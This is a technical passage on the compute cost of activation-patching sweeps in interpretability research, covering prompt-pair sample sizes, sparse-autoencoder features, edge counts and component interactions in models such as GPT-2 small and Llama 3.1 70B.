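The formula is too optimistic if the pairs share words. In a second dataset, Kramár and colleagues tested how models choose between "a" and "an". They matched ten objects that take "a" with ten that take "an" to make 100 pairs. If a node's effect depends only on the first object, the pairs give just ten different values. The standard error is then s / √10 instead of s / √100, more than three times as large. Adding new objects would help much more than new combinations of the same ones.

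Wulff and Cangelosi used a much larger sample of 10,000 time steps from recorded robot demonstrations. Patching each of the 32 layers in one model's movement module at each time step would take 320,000 patched runs for each way of corrupting the instruction. They used attribution patching to select layers and tested those with exact patching. The sample is large enough to average over many camera images and robot positions, but the recordings cover only ten tasks, so the instructions, which are the subject of the study, vary much less.

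### Why more nodes need more pairs

A larger sweep also produces more false positives. With enough nodes, some that have no effect on average will appear important because of the particular prompt pairs sampled. The researcher needs enough pairs for a real effect to exceed the largest of these chance effects.

Suppose that n nodes have an average effect of zero and that their errors are independent and follow a Gaussian distribution, the usual bell curve. The probability that one error is larger than t standard errors, in either direction, is less than e^(−t²/2). The expected number of such errors among n nodes is therefore less than n × e^(−t²/2). Setting this expression to 1 gives t = √(2 ln n), where ln is the natural logarithm. The largest chance effect is then roughly:

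largest chance effect ≈ s × √(2 ln n / pairs)

A real effect of size d stands out if it is larger than this. Solving for the number of pairs gives:

pairs needed ≈ 2 × (s / d)² × ln n

The number of pairs thus grows only with the logarithm of the number of nodes. ln n is 4.97 for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small and 17.35 for the 34.4 million neuron nodes of Llama 3.1 70B on the short prompt. The larger sweep therefore needs only about 3.5 times as many pairs, although it has 239,000 times as many nodes. Extending the prompt to 1,024 tokens multiplies the nodes by 68 and the pairs by 1.24.

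If s is 0.2 and the real effect is 0.05, the formula gives 159 pairs for the heads and 555 for the neuron nodes. The head sweep then takes about 23,000 patched runs and the neuron sweep 19 billion. Almost all of the increase comes from the larger number of nodes.

The ratio of 3.5 is approximate. The formula overestimates the largest chance effect, especially when n is small, and calculating the probabilities exactly raises the ratio to 4.2. The estimate of the real effect also has random error, so with the number of pairs above, the estimate would fall below the threshold about half the time. Keeping it above the threshold 95 percent of the time takes 368 pairs for the heads and 909 for the neuron nodes, a ratio of 2.5.

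The assumptions matter more than these refinements. All nodes in a sweep use the same pairs, so their errors are often correlated, and the effective number of separate chances is smaller than n. Nodes that respond to a single name raise the number of pairs needed, because they produce extreme values more often than a Gaussian distribution would. The comparison also assumes that s / d is the same for heads and neurons. If a neuron's effect is half as large as a head's, relative to its variation between pairs, the researcher needs four times as many pairs, which is more than the whole increase from the logarithm.

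The threshold for calling a node important should also depend on the number of nodes. Zhang and Nanda count a head as detected if its effect is at least two standard deviations from the average across all heads. In a Gaussian distribution, about 4.6 percent of values are that far from the average. At that rate, the threshold would select 6 or 7 of 144 heads, few enough to examine individually, but 1.6 million of 34.4 million neuron nodes.

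Using more prompt pairs reduces only random error. Even with 500 prompts, Zhang and Nanda detected only one of the three main heads that copy the right name to the output, though they detected no heads outside the known circuit. They conclude that finding the rest requires path patching and manual inspection.

### Counting a sweep from 2022

Meng and colleagues combine all of these multipliers in their search for factual knowledge in GPT-2 XL. One of their prompts is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle". They corrupt it by adding random noise to the vectors that represent the subject, "The Space Needle", before the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors. Because the words stay the same, the token positions in the clean and corrupted runs always line up, and the researchers don't need to find a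 matching second prompt.

For every layer and token position, Meng and colleagues restored the residual stream, the MLP output and the attention output in three separate runs. They restored the MLP and attention outputs over windows of ten layers, but this does not change the count, because they shortened the windows at the ends of the model and so kept one for each of the 48 layers. They repeated the process with ten noise samples for each of 1,000 facts.

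| Factor | Number | Patched runs so far |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 48 | 48 |
| Token positions in the example prompt | 7 | 336 |
| Types of activation | 3 | 1,008 |
| Noise samples | 10 | 10,080 |
| Facts | 1,000 | 10,080,000 |

The prompts differ in length, so the total depends on their average number of tokens. Each token in that average adds 1.44 million runs, so an average of 15 tokens would bring the total to 21.6 million. The unpatched runs, one clean and ten corrupted for each fact, add only 11,000.

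The noise samples account for a factor of ten, but they reduce only part of the error in the average:

variance of the average = (variance between facts) / facts + (variance between noise samples) / (facts × noise samples)

Using 10,000 facts with one noise sample each would take the same number of patched runs and give a more precise average, because the first term would be ten times smaller and the second would not change. Repeated noise samples still help produce a reliable grid for each fact.

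On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at a single position recovered at most 8.7 points, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts as the model processes the end of the subject's name. Patching all positions at once would not have shown them where in the sentence this happens. The decisive token differed for some prompts, such as the question of who developed Windows Media Player, where it was "Windows", the first word of the name.

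Zhang and Nanda later tested the MLP result by replacing the subject with another real one instead of adding noise. They used 145 pairs and patched only the last token of the subject, with one window for each layer. This takes about 48 × 145 = 6,960 patched runs for each window size, less than a thousandth of the original total. The peak in the middle layers was two to five times as high with noise as with real replacements. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal processing by creating inputs unlike any it was trained on. Adding more facts or noise samples would make the original averages more precise but would not remove this difference.

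## Why sparse-autoencoder features can need fewer runs than neurons

A neuron sweep has to test every neuron at every position, because in most language models nearly all neurons have a nonzero value that can differ between the two prompts. A sparse autoencoder represents the same activations as features, and almost all features are exactly zero on any given token. If a feature is zero on both prompts, patching it changes nothing, so the researcher can record an effect of zero without running the model. A set of features can therefore need far fewer runs than the set of neurons, even when it is larger.

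### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train for one place in a language model, such as the MLP output of a particular layer. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe it as a pair of functions. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of feature values:

f(x) = σ(W x + c)

W and c are learned weights, and σ sets small values to exactly zero. In the version McDougall and colleagues mainly use, each feature has its own learned threshold, and any value below it becomes zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the features that remain:

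reconstruction = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Each d is a fixed vector giving the direction of one feature, and b is a constant. The full set of directions is the dictionary. Training penalises poor reconstruction and a large number of nonzero features. The average number of nonzero, or active, features per token is called L0.

The reconstruction is never perfect, so a full description of the activation needs an error term:

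x = reconstruction + error

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) reports that the sparse autoencoders' reconstruction error accounts for 1 to 15 percent of the variance in the activations of Pythia-70M, a small model.

Researchers use features mainly because they are easier to understand than neurons, and needing fewer runs is a side benefit. When Marks and colleagues asked people to rate how interpretable each unit was on a scale from 0 to 100, randomly chosen features averaged 52.8 and randomly chosen neurons averaged 32.6.

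### Patching one feature

To patch one feature in the denoising direction, the researcher encodes the activation from both unpatched runs, gives the feature its clean value, and leaves everything else as it was in the corrupted run. The constant, the error and all the other features then cancel out of the difference, which leaves:

patched x = corrupted x + (clean f − corrupted f) × d

The patched run therefore only has to add a multiple of one direction to the activation. The basic formula for the number of forward passes still applies, with features as the sites.

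When the researcher keeps the reconstruction error in place, patching a feature that has the same value on both prompts leaves the run exactly as it was, so such features can be skipped without approximation. If the researcher instead replaced the activation with its reconstruction, every patched run would also include the damage done by the missing error.

Some researchers use zero ablation instead. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) removes a feature by subtracting f × d from the residual stream. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) does the same at every token at once in a vision model. Removing a feature can have an effect only if the feature is active on the prompt, so a second prompt adds no nodes.

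Marks and colleagues also treat the error as its own node, which adds one node per dictionary and position. This is a small addition, but leaving it out could hide a large effect. When they removed the residual stream errors from the circuits they had found, the model's performance dropped severely. Removing the attention and MLP output errors reduced performance less.

### Two counts for a 70-billion-parameter model

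The naive count includes every feature in every dictionary:

all feature nodes = features per dictionary × dictionaries × positions

The effective count is the number of features active on the clean prompt, the corrupted prompt or both, summed over all dictionaries and positions.

Suppose Llama 3.1 70B had one dictionary for the MLP output of each of its 80 layers, with 65,536 features per dictionary and 100 active features per token. On a prompt of 15 tokens, the naive count is:

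65,536 × 80 × 15 = 78,643,200

This is more than twice the 34.4 million neuron nodes. The effective count depends on how many active features the two prompts share. It is 100 × 80 × 15 = 120,000 if the same 100 features are active on both prompts, and 240,000 if the prompts share none. The error nodes add 1,200.

| Nodes for one prompt pair | 15 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 34,406,400 | 2,348,810,240 |
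| All features | 78,643,200 | 5,368,709,120 |
| Active features, all shared | 120,000 | 8,192,000 |
| Active features, none shared | 240,000 | 16,384,000 |

Patching the active features takes 143 to 287 times fewer runs than patching the neurons. In both sweeps, patching positions before the first difference between the prompts has no effect, so skipping them reduces both counts by the same factor.

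With 100 prompt pairs, the short prompt takes 12 to 24 million patched runs. The active features differ from pair to pair, but the researcher can skip any feature that is inactive on both prompts of a pair, because it contributes zero to the average.

The same shortcut can work for neurons when their activations are often exactly zero, as in models whose MLPs use the ReLU function, which sets all negative values to zero. GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 use smoother functions that rarely give exact zeros.

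### Why the estimate differs from a 20- to 50-fold reduction

Kramár and colleagues estimate that features reduce the number of nodes 20- to 50-fold. They base this on early autoencoders with 10 to 20 active features per token for a layer of about 500 neurons. The reduction is just the ratio of these two numbers:

reduction = neurons per layer / active features per layer

Llama 3.1 70B has 28,672 neurons per layer, 57 times as many as in those early experiments, but the example assumes only 5 to 10 times as many active features. If the number of active features grew in proportion to the neurons, each layer would have roughly 570 to 1,150 of them per token. The sweep would then take 0.7 to 1.4 million runs if the prompts shared all their active features, and up to twice as many if they shared none.

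Which assumption is better depends on how many features a large model needs for a good reconstruction, which Kramár and colleagues called an open question in 2024. Developers have since kept L0 low even in larger models. McDougall and colleagues, for example, use the same L0 targets for models with 270 million and 27 billion parameters. This shows that dictionaries with low L0 can be trained for large models, but not that their errors are equally harmless at every size.

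### What published dictionaries look like

Gemma Scope 2 is a set of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models. The table compares some of its dictionaries with those that Marks and colleagues trained for Pythia-70M. It gives target L0 values for Gemma Scope 2 and measured L0 averages for each layer of Pythia-70M.

| Model and place | Features per dictionary | Active features per token |
|---|---|---|
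| Gemma 3, every layer | 16,384 or 262,144 | 10 or 100 |
| Gemma 3, four selected layers | 16,384 to about 1 million | 10, 50 or 150 |
| Pythia-70M, MLP outputs | 32,768 | 5 to 160 |
| Pythia-70M, attention outputs | 32,768 | 127 to 215 |
| Pythia-70M, residual stream | 32,768 | 54 to 108 |

Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers of 21,504 neurons, which makes 20 million neuron nodes on the short prompt. With one site per layer, the larger dictionaries would give 244 million feature nodes and the smaller ones 15 million. At a given L0, however, dictionary size doesn't change the effective count. An L0 of 100 gives 93,000 to 186,000 nodes, and an L0 of 10 gives a tenth of that.

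Both ends of this range resemble what researchers use. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) analysed every layer of Gemma 3 27B with 16,384-feature dictionaries and an L0 of 10 to 20. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used the standard dictionaries for the older Gemma 2 models, whose L0 is close to 100. For Llama 3.1 8B, it used dictionaries from the Llama Scope collection that have 32,768 features, eight times the width of the residual stream. The 65,536 features in the 70B example are also eight times the width of that model's residual stream.

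*Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends dictionaries with 262,144 features and an L0 of 30 to 60 for most purposes. Google's page for one set of these dictionaries, *gemma scope 2 4b it*, also recommends the middle range of L0. Dictionaries with a target L0 in this range exist for only four layers of each model, so a sweep over all layers has to use a target of 10 or 100.

Cross-layer transcoders, a design from Anthropic, can be even sparser. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single activation. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Information that persists through many layers may need only one active feature instead of one per layer.

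Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, used cross-layer transcoders with about 426,000 features for Gemma 2 2B and 524,000 for Llama 3.2 1B. An average prompt had 5,190 active feature nodes in Gemma and 4,188 in Llama, over all layers and positions. Gemma has about 3.6 million neuron nodes on a 15-token prompt. If their prompts averaged about 15 tokens, patching every active feature in Gemma would take nearly 700 times fewer runs than patching every neuron, or nearly 350 times fewer if the clean and corrupted prompts shared no active features.

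### Where the advantage shrinks

A sweep needs fewer runs with a sparser dictionary, but the reconstruction is less accurate. McDougall and colleagues found that raising L0 improves the reconstruction with little effect on how interpretable the features are. A sparser dictionary therefore leaves more of the model's computation in the error term, which the sweep can test only as a single block. In the 70B example, raising L0 from 100 to 150 increases the number of nodes to between 180,000 and 360,000.

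The type of dictionary also affects the number of runs. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports that, at the same L0, transcoders harmed the predictions of Gemma 2 2B more than autoencoders trained on the MLP outputs did. Transcoders could therefore need more active features, and so more runs, to match the autoencoders' accuracy.

Using several dictionaries per layer also adds nodes. Marks and colleagues trained separate dictionaries for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of each of Pythia-70M's six layers, plus one for the token embeddings. Their L0 values sum to 1,864 active features per token, compared with 12,288 neurons in the whole model. The number of nodes falls only 3- to 7-fold, depending on how many active features the prompts share. With the MLP dictionaries alone, the reduction would be 12- to 23-fold. However, sweeping all the dictionaries also tests the attention outputs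 and the residual stream, which a neuron sweep does not.

Long prompts do not reduce the advantage if the researcher patches each position separately, because the run counts for features and neurons both grow in proportion to the length. They can reduce it if the researcher patches each feature at all positions at once, because the researcher then has to test every feature that is active anywhere in either prompt, and a long text activates many different features.

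In the Pythia-70M dictionaries, 12 to 45 percent of the features, depending on the dictionary, were active at least once in a batch of 512 tokens. The same percentages in the 70B example would mean 0.6 to 2.4 million active features. The 70B model has 2.3 million neurons, so patching features would need about a quarter as many runs as patching neurons at best, and slightly more at worst. A prompt of 1,024 tokens would probably activate more features, although a single coherent text may reuse features more often than a mixed batch.

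Training the dictionaries can take more computation than the sweep. Marks and colleagues call it the main bottleneck in applying their method to larger models. They used about 2 billion tokens per dictionary, and running a model on that many tokens takes about as much computation as 131 million forward passes on the short prompt. One set of runs can supply training data for all the dictionaries. In Pythia-70M, using features instead of neurons saves 128,000 to 156,000 passes per prompt pair, so a researcher would need about 840 to 1,020 pairs just to offset the computation used to collect the training data.

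In the 70B example, the saving is about 34 million passes per pair. If 2 billion tokens were enough there too, the savings from four pairs would offset the compute needed to collect the data. That excludes training the dictionaries, which would have 86 billion parameters in total, more than the model itself. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that producing Gemma Scope 2 involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than 1 trillion parameters. Researchers who use a model with public dictionaries avoid this work but are limited to the layers and L0 values that the developers chose.

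### How researchers have scored features

Most work on features has not patched them exhaustively. Marks and colleagues looked for the features that Pythia-70M uses to match verbs to their subjects. In "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the next verb has to agree with "athlete". They used gradients to estimate the effect of every feature and reconstruction error, and kept those whose estimates exceeded a threshold.

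In a check on 30 inputs, the estimates generally agreed well with exact patching effects, but the simplest estimate was too low for the first MLP and the early residual stream. Patching every active feature would have been feasible on a model this small, taking roughly 336,000 to 671,000 runs with six tokens per input.

In the resulting circuits, fewer than 100 features and error nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas the same method needed about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Marks and colleagues note that this comparison is not entirely fair, because each error node is a whole vector and can carry much more information than a neuron. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also disputes that small circuits require features. However, the size of the final circuit does not affect how many runs an exhaustive sweep needs. Features can need fewer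 runs because a researcher can skip inactive ones in advance, but has to patch an unimportant neuron to find out that it is unimportant.

Later work has mostly kept to faster methods. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) inserted autoencoders and transcoders into the model to make the connections between features linear, so they could calculate effects through these connections directly. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* explains that researchers usually approximate the effects because calculating them exactly for every component takes a lot of compute. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) write in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that feature-level methods now reach tens of thousands of components.

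Chen and colleagues came closer to an exhaustive sweep. One method they compared tests active features one at a time, which took more than 4,000 forward passes per prompt. Their name-task dataset has 2,000 prompts, so testing every active feature on all of them would take about 8.4 million patched runs for Llama 3.2 1B and 10.4 million for Gemma 2 2B.

Most of these runs showed no effect. On average, 185 features per prompt had a nonzero effect in Gemma 2 2B, and 255 in Llama 3.2 1B. Chen and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, meaning that when one feature changes, others that carry similar information compensate. For example, they found that a feature that responds to words beginning with "J" and another that responds to "Jacob" had strongly overlapping effects. Rounding may also have turned some very small effects into zeros.

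The exact effects were useful for finding the most important features but not for ranking the rest. Chen and colleagues selected a fixed number of features by exact effect or by gradient estimate, then measured how much the model's predictions changed when it was restricted to those features. In Llama 3.2 1B, the 50 features with the largest exact effects did slightly better than the 50 with the largest gradient estimates, with a difference from the original predictions of 1.26 compared with 1.33. With 200 features, the exact method improved only to 1.22, while the gradient method reached 0.85. Patching redundant features one at a time can therefore miss a contribution they make together.

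## Patching connections and combinations of components

When a researcher patches a component's output, every later component that reads this output receives the new value. The result shows whether the component matters, but not which later components use it. To find out, the researcher can patch a single connection, or edge, so that only one later component receives the new value. The researcher can also patch several components in the same run to see whether they depend on each other or replace each other. Sweeping over edges or combinations of components can take far more runs than sweeping over single heads.

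### How to patch a single connection

Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can change what component B receives from component A and leave everything else as it was:

patched input of B = clean input of B − clean output of A + corrupted output of A

This formula is for noising. In the patched run, B computes its output from the altered sum, while all other components read the ordinary stream. B's new output then affects everything after B. If B is an attention head, A can affect its query, key and value separately, so three edges connect A and B.

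This is a form of path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced to study the name task. Their version is slightly coarser because it patches the whole connection from one head to another, or to the logits, including any influence that passes through the MLPs in between.

Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backwards instead of testing every connection. They patched each head's connection to the logits at the final token and found three "name mover" heads that copy the right name to the output, and two "negative name movers" that make that name less likely. They then patched the connections from earlier heads to the name movers' queries and found four heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Each step tests at most 144 heads, so several steps take only a few hundred patched runs per prompt pair. However, each later step depends on having found the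 right heads in the previous one.

### Counting the edges of GPT-2 small

In GPT-2 small, 157 components write to the residual stream: the token embedding, 144 heads and 12 MLPs. The query, key and value inputs of each head read from the stream, as do the MLPs and the final step that computes the logits. Each of these is connected to every component that writes before it, even many layers earlier, because outputs remain in the stream.

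With layers numbered from 0, each head in layer l can read from the embedding and from the 13 components in each of the l earlier layers, for a total of 1 + 13l sources. The MLP in layer l can also read from the 12 heads in its own layer.

| Reader | Edges in layer l | Edges in all 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value inputs of 12 heads | 36 × (1 + 13l) | 31,320 |
| MLP | 13 + 13l | 1,014 |
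| Logits | none | 157 |
| Total | | 32,491 |

This is the figure that Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, round to 32,000. For other models, let L be the number of layers, H the number of heads per layer, and r the number of query, key and value inputs per layer. The rule becomes:

S = L + (H + 1) × L × (L − 1) / 2

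edges = r × S + (S + L × H) + (1 + L × (H + 1))

S is the number of earlier components available to the heads, added up over all layers. The three terms in the second line are the numbers of edges into the heads, MLPs and logits. CodeLlama-13B has 40 layers with 40 heads each, so the rule gives 3,877,661 edges. This agrees with the 3.88 million in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024).

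In models with grouped-query attention, r depends on whether the researcher gives each query head its own copy of the shared keys and values. Llama 3.1 70B has 64 query heads per layer, so r is 192 with separate copies. Without them, r is 80, because the model computes only 8 keys and 8 values per layer.

| Model | Heads | Edges, separate keys and values | Edges, shared keys and values |
|---|---|---|---|
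| GPT-2 small | 144 | 32,491 | not applicable |
| Gemma 2 2B | 208 | 74,218 | 50,610 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 336 | 179,749 | 79,813 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 1,592,881 | 805,681 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 39,667,961 | 16,654,201 |

For each prompt pair, an edge sweep takes one patched run per edge plus the usual two unpatched runs. With 100 pairs, that is 3.2 million forward passes for GPT-2 small and 1.7 or 4.0 billion for Llama 3.1 70B. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, give the number of passes as 2 × edges × samples. This is about twice as many because they count two runs for every edge, although a single unpatched run can serve all edges.

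### Why edges grow with the square of the number of components

Almost all edges lead from one head to another. With separate keys and values, there are three inputs for every head, and each input can read from about half of all heads, since on average half of them come earlier. This gives a simple approximation:

edges ≈ 3 × heads × heads / 2 = 1.5 × heads²

The estimated number of edges is 31,104 for GPT-2 small and 39.3 million for Llama 3.1 70B, both within 5 percent of the exact count. Doubling the number of heads roughly quadruples the number of edges. Llama 3.1 70B has 36 times as many heads as GPT-2 small but 1,221 times as many edges, or 513 times as many if shared keys and values are counted once.

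A sweep over edges is slightly smaller than a sweep over neurons in GPT-2 small, but 7 to 17 times larger in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 2.3 million neurons. Even GPT-2 small has too many connections between individual neurons to patch each one. Each of the 3,072 MLP neurons in a layer can receive input from every MLP neuron in earlier layers, so the 66 pairs of layers contain 3,072² × 66 = 623 million edges between MLP neurons alone.

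Patching each token position separately multiplies the count again. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports an average of 585,000 to 593,000 edges for GPT-2 small on the name task, depending on the order of the names, and about 25.7 million for Llama 3 8B. These are 18 and 16 times the counts without positions, which is roughly the number of tokens in such a prompt. If the count is likewise multiplied by the number of tokens, Llama 3.1 70B would have about 595 million edges on the 15-token prompt and 41 billion on the 1,024-token prompt.

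An edge is only one step in the route from the input to the output. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to complete paths. They begin with a network of two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the stream:

output = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path, because a path can go through or around each layer. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give every path its own copy of the input so they can replace one copy with a different prompt without changing the others.

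In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can bypass the attention heads or go through one of their 36 inputs, and then bypass the MLP or go through it. That makes 37 × 2 = 74 options per layer and 74¹², or about 3 × 10²², paths through all 12 layers. This is too many to test one at a time, so Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues test a hypothesis about a whole set of paths by patching all the paths that are unimportant under the hypothesis.

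They applied this to heads that continue repeated text, in a small model with two attention layers and no MLPs. Separate hypotheses about the queries, keys and values of these heads explained 49 to 64 percent of the heads' effect. The combined hypothesis explained only 28 percent, and adding more paths raised this to 49 percent.

### What exact edge patching has found

Conmy and colleagues automated the backwards search in an algorithm called ACDC. It starts at the logits and tests the edges into each component one at a time, replacing each edge's value with its value from the corrupted prompt. If the model's output probabilities change by less than a chosen threshold, the edge stays corrupted for the rest of the search. In one experiment, GPT-2 small had to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which researchers had previously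 found by hand.

Unlike an exhaustive sweep, ACDC tests each edge while the edges it has already rejected remain corrupted. This accounts for some combined effects, but the result can depend on the order of the tests, as Conmy and colleagues observed in one case. The number of steps is still proportional to the number of edges, so ACDC does not avoid the scaling problem.

Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of every edge separately, but only for GPT-2 small on the name task, because of the computation required. They found that the effects vary greatly between prompts. By the earlier formula, detecting a real effect a quarter as large as the standard deviation takes 332 pairs for the 32,491 edges, about twice as many as for the 144 heads. The edge sweep would then take 10.8 million patched runs.

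*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), has the broadest comparison of exact edge patching with faster methods. It includes exact edge patching results for GPT-2 small and Qwen 2.5 0.5B but not for Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.1 8B, and it leaves out any method that took more than a week. Even on the two smaller models, it used fewer examples for exact patching than for the other methods. Using all 10,000 of the benchmark's training examples for the name task would have taken 325 million patched runs on GPT-2 small and 1.8 billion on Qwen.

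Mueller and colleagues attribute the long runtimes to the number of edges, which rises steeply in larger models. This explains why they left out Llama 3.1 8B, but not why they left out Gemma 2 2B, which has fewer than half as many edges as Qwen because it has only 8 heads per layer. They more likely left out Gemma because each run takes more compute, since it has about five times as many parameters as Qwen.

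To score a method, Mueller and colleagues rank all edges by their estimated effects, keep the highest-ranked ones and set the rest to their values on a second prompt. They measure how much of the model's logit difference remains. They repeat this for circuits of different sizes, from 0.1 percent of the edges to all of them, and plot the results as a curve. The table shows the average distance between this curve and full recovery, so 0 is the best possible score.

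| Method | GPT-2 small, name task | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, name task | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Exact patching scored best on GPT-2 small, although the three gradient methods, which only estimate the effects, came very close. On Qwen, it did much worse than all three. The benchmark's other score, the area under the same curve, is higher when a method finds edges that help the model answer correctly. On GPT-2 small, exact patching scored 2.30 by this measure, compared with 1.85 for the best gradient method. On Qwen's name task, it scored 1.21, behind both versions of integrated gradients (1.63) but ahead of edge attribution patching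 (0.26).

Mueller and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the poor results. Using fewer examples may have made the averages less accurate. Exact patching also tests each edge separately, and separate effects may not predict what happens when many edges change together. However, the gradient methods also estimate separate effects, so this limitation alone cannot explain why they did better.

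The benchmark also includes a small model that researchers trained to solve the name task with a known circuit. The score for this model is the probability that an edge in the circuit ranks above an edge outside it. Exact patching scored 0.28, below the random ranking (0.44), while the gradient methods scored between 0.71 and 0.81. The model has 6 layers with 4 heads each, or 1,108 edges by the rule above. An exact sweep takes little compute at this size, so a shortage of examples is a less convincing explanation here.

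### How many combinations there are

There are n × (n − 1) / 2 ways to choose two of n components. A sweep of combinations of every size, from no components to all of them, takes 2ⁿ runs, because each component is either patched or not.

| Components | Number | Pairs | Triples | All subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layers | 12 | 66 | 220 | 4,096 |
| GPT-2 small, heads | 144 | 10,296 | 487,344 | 2 × 10⁴³ |
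| Llama 3.1 70B, layers | 80 | 3,160 | 82,160 | 1 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 70B, heads | 5,120 | 13,104,640 | 22.4 billion | about 10¹⁵⁴¹ |

Patching every pair of heads in GPT-2 small is feasible and takes about a third as many runs as patching every edge. Patching an edge tests whether one head directly influences another, while patching a pair tests the effect of changing both heads together. Two heads can have a strong combined effect without any connection between them, for example if they supply the same information to a third head.

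Testing all subsets is possible only for a small number of components. Testing every subset of the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identified in the name task would take 2²⁶, or about 67 million, runs per prompt pair. They sorted these heads into seven classes by function, and testing every combination of whole classes would take only 2⁷ = 128 runs.

### What single patches miss

Combinations would not need runs of their own if the effect of patching two components always equaled the sum of their separate effects. The difference between the two is the interaction:

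interaction = effect of patching both − effect of patching A − effect of patching B

Measuring the interaction between two components takes four runs: one with neither component patched, one with each patched alone, and one with both patched. In a sweep over all pairs, many pairs share the same single-component runs, so each pair adds only one run. For the heads of GPT-2 small, the total in the noising direction is 2 + 144 + 10,296 = 10,442 forward passes per prompt pair.

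Vaidvanathan and colleagues give an example from the task of completing a sentence with a later year. Replacing the layer 1 MLP's output in GPT-2 small with an average value lowered their metric by 0.374, and doing the same for layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Replacing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate drops. This difference is the interaction between the two MLPs. They partly compensate for each other, so testing each one separately underestimates how much they matter together.

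Wang and colleagues found a more extreme case in the name task. GPT-2 small still performed well when they disabled any single MLP after the first layer, but it could no longer do the task when they disabled all of these MLPs together.

The same formula works for groups. On 1,000 prompt pairs, Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 26 circuit heads with their values on prompts with three unrelated names, which lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Replacing the other 118 heads instead lowered it by 1.44. If the effects added up, replacing all 144 heads would lower it by 6.19, but it fell by only 3.68. On 860 of the 1,000 pairs, replacing all the heads lowered the logit difference less than replacing only the 26 circuit heads.

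The interaction between the two groups is about −2.5. The 118 heads help the model when the circuit is intact, but once the circuit is disabled, they push the model towards the wrong name. A sweep that patches one head at a time in an otherwise intact model measures only their helpful effect.

Measuring a head's interaction with the rest of the model takes no extra runs if the researcher has already swept in both directions. The four runs needed are the clean, corrupted, noising and denoising runs, and the interaction is the noising effect minus the denoising effect. For head 9 in layer 9, a name mover, these effects are 0.29 and 2.58, and the interaction is −2.28 when calculated from the unrounded values. It is negative because the rest of the model makes up for most of the loss when the researcher noises this head.

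For head 5 in layer 5, which helps detect the repeated name, the interaction is 1.08 − 0.02 = 1.06. The head's output is almost useless unless later heads also have the information they need to act on it. Of nine circuit heads that detect the repetition, denoising ranks only one among the model's top 26 heads, while noising ranks all nine there.

### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers by disabling the three regular name movers and looking for heads that had gained influence. They selected eight heads, four of which behave much like regular name movers. In measurements by Vaidvanathan and colleagues, these four rank between 4th and 12th of the 144 heads under denoising, but between 15th and 128th under noising.

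Patching the name movers as a group changes the effects of some of the eight heads. Head 2 in layer 10 has a noising effect of 0.05 in the intact model and 0.31 once the name movers are disabled. Head 2 in layer 11 switches from harming the task (an effect of −0.36) to helping it (0.24).

However, a head can have a low noising score without being a backup for the name movers. Three of the four heads that resemble name movers have almost the same effect whether or not the name movers are active. Their scores are low because they interact with other parts of the model, which a researcher can identify only by patching each head together with specific other heads.

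Such a search takes 141 runs per prompt pair if the researcher already knows to disable the three name movers, which are patched together with each of the remaining 141 heads in turn. Without that knowledge, testing every group of four heads would take 17.2 million runs per pair. Vaidvanathan and colleagues suggest using the size and sign of each head's interaction with the rest of the model to narrow the search, but caution that this does not replace testing combinations.

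They also patched selected pairs of heads, combining each of the four heads that steer the name movers with each of the nine heads that detect the repetition, for 36 pairs in total. In every pair, each head had less effect once the other was disabled. This is expected if the two groups form a chain, because a second break matters less once the chain is already broken. The steering heads also influence the negative name movers. Disabling head 6 in layer 8 roughly halved the harm done by each of the two negative name movers.

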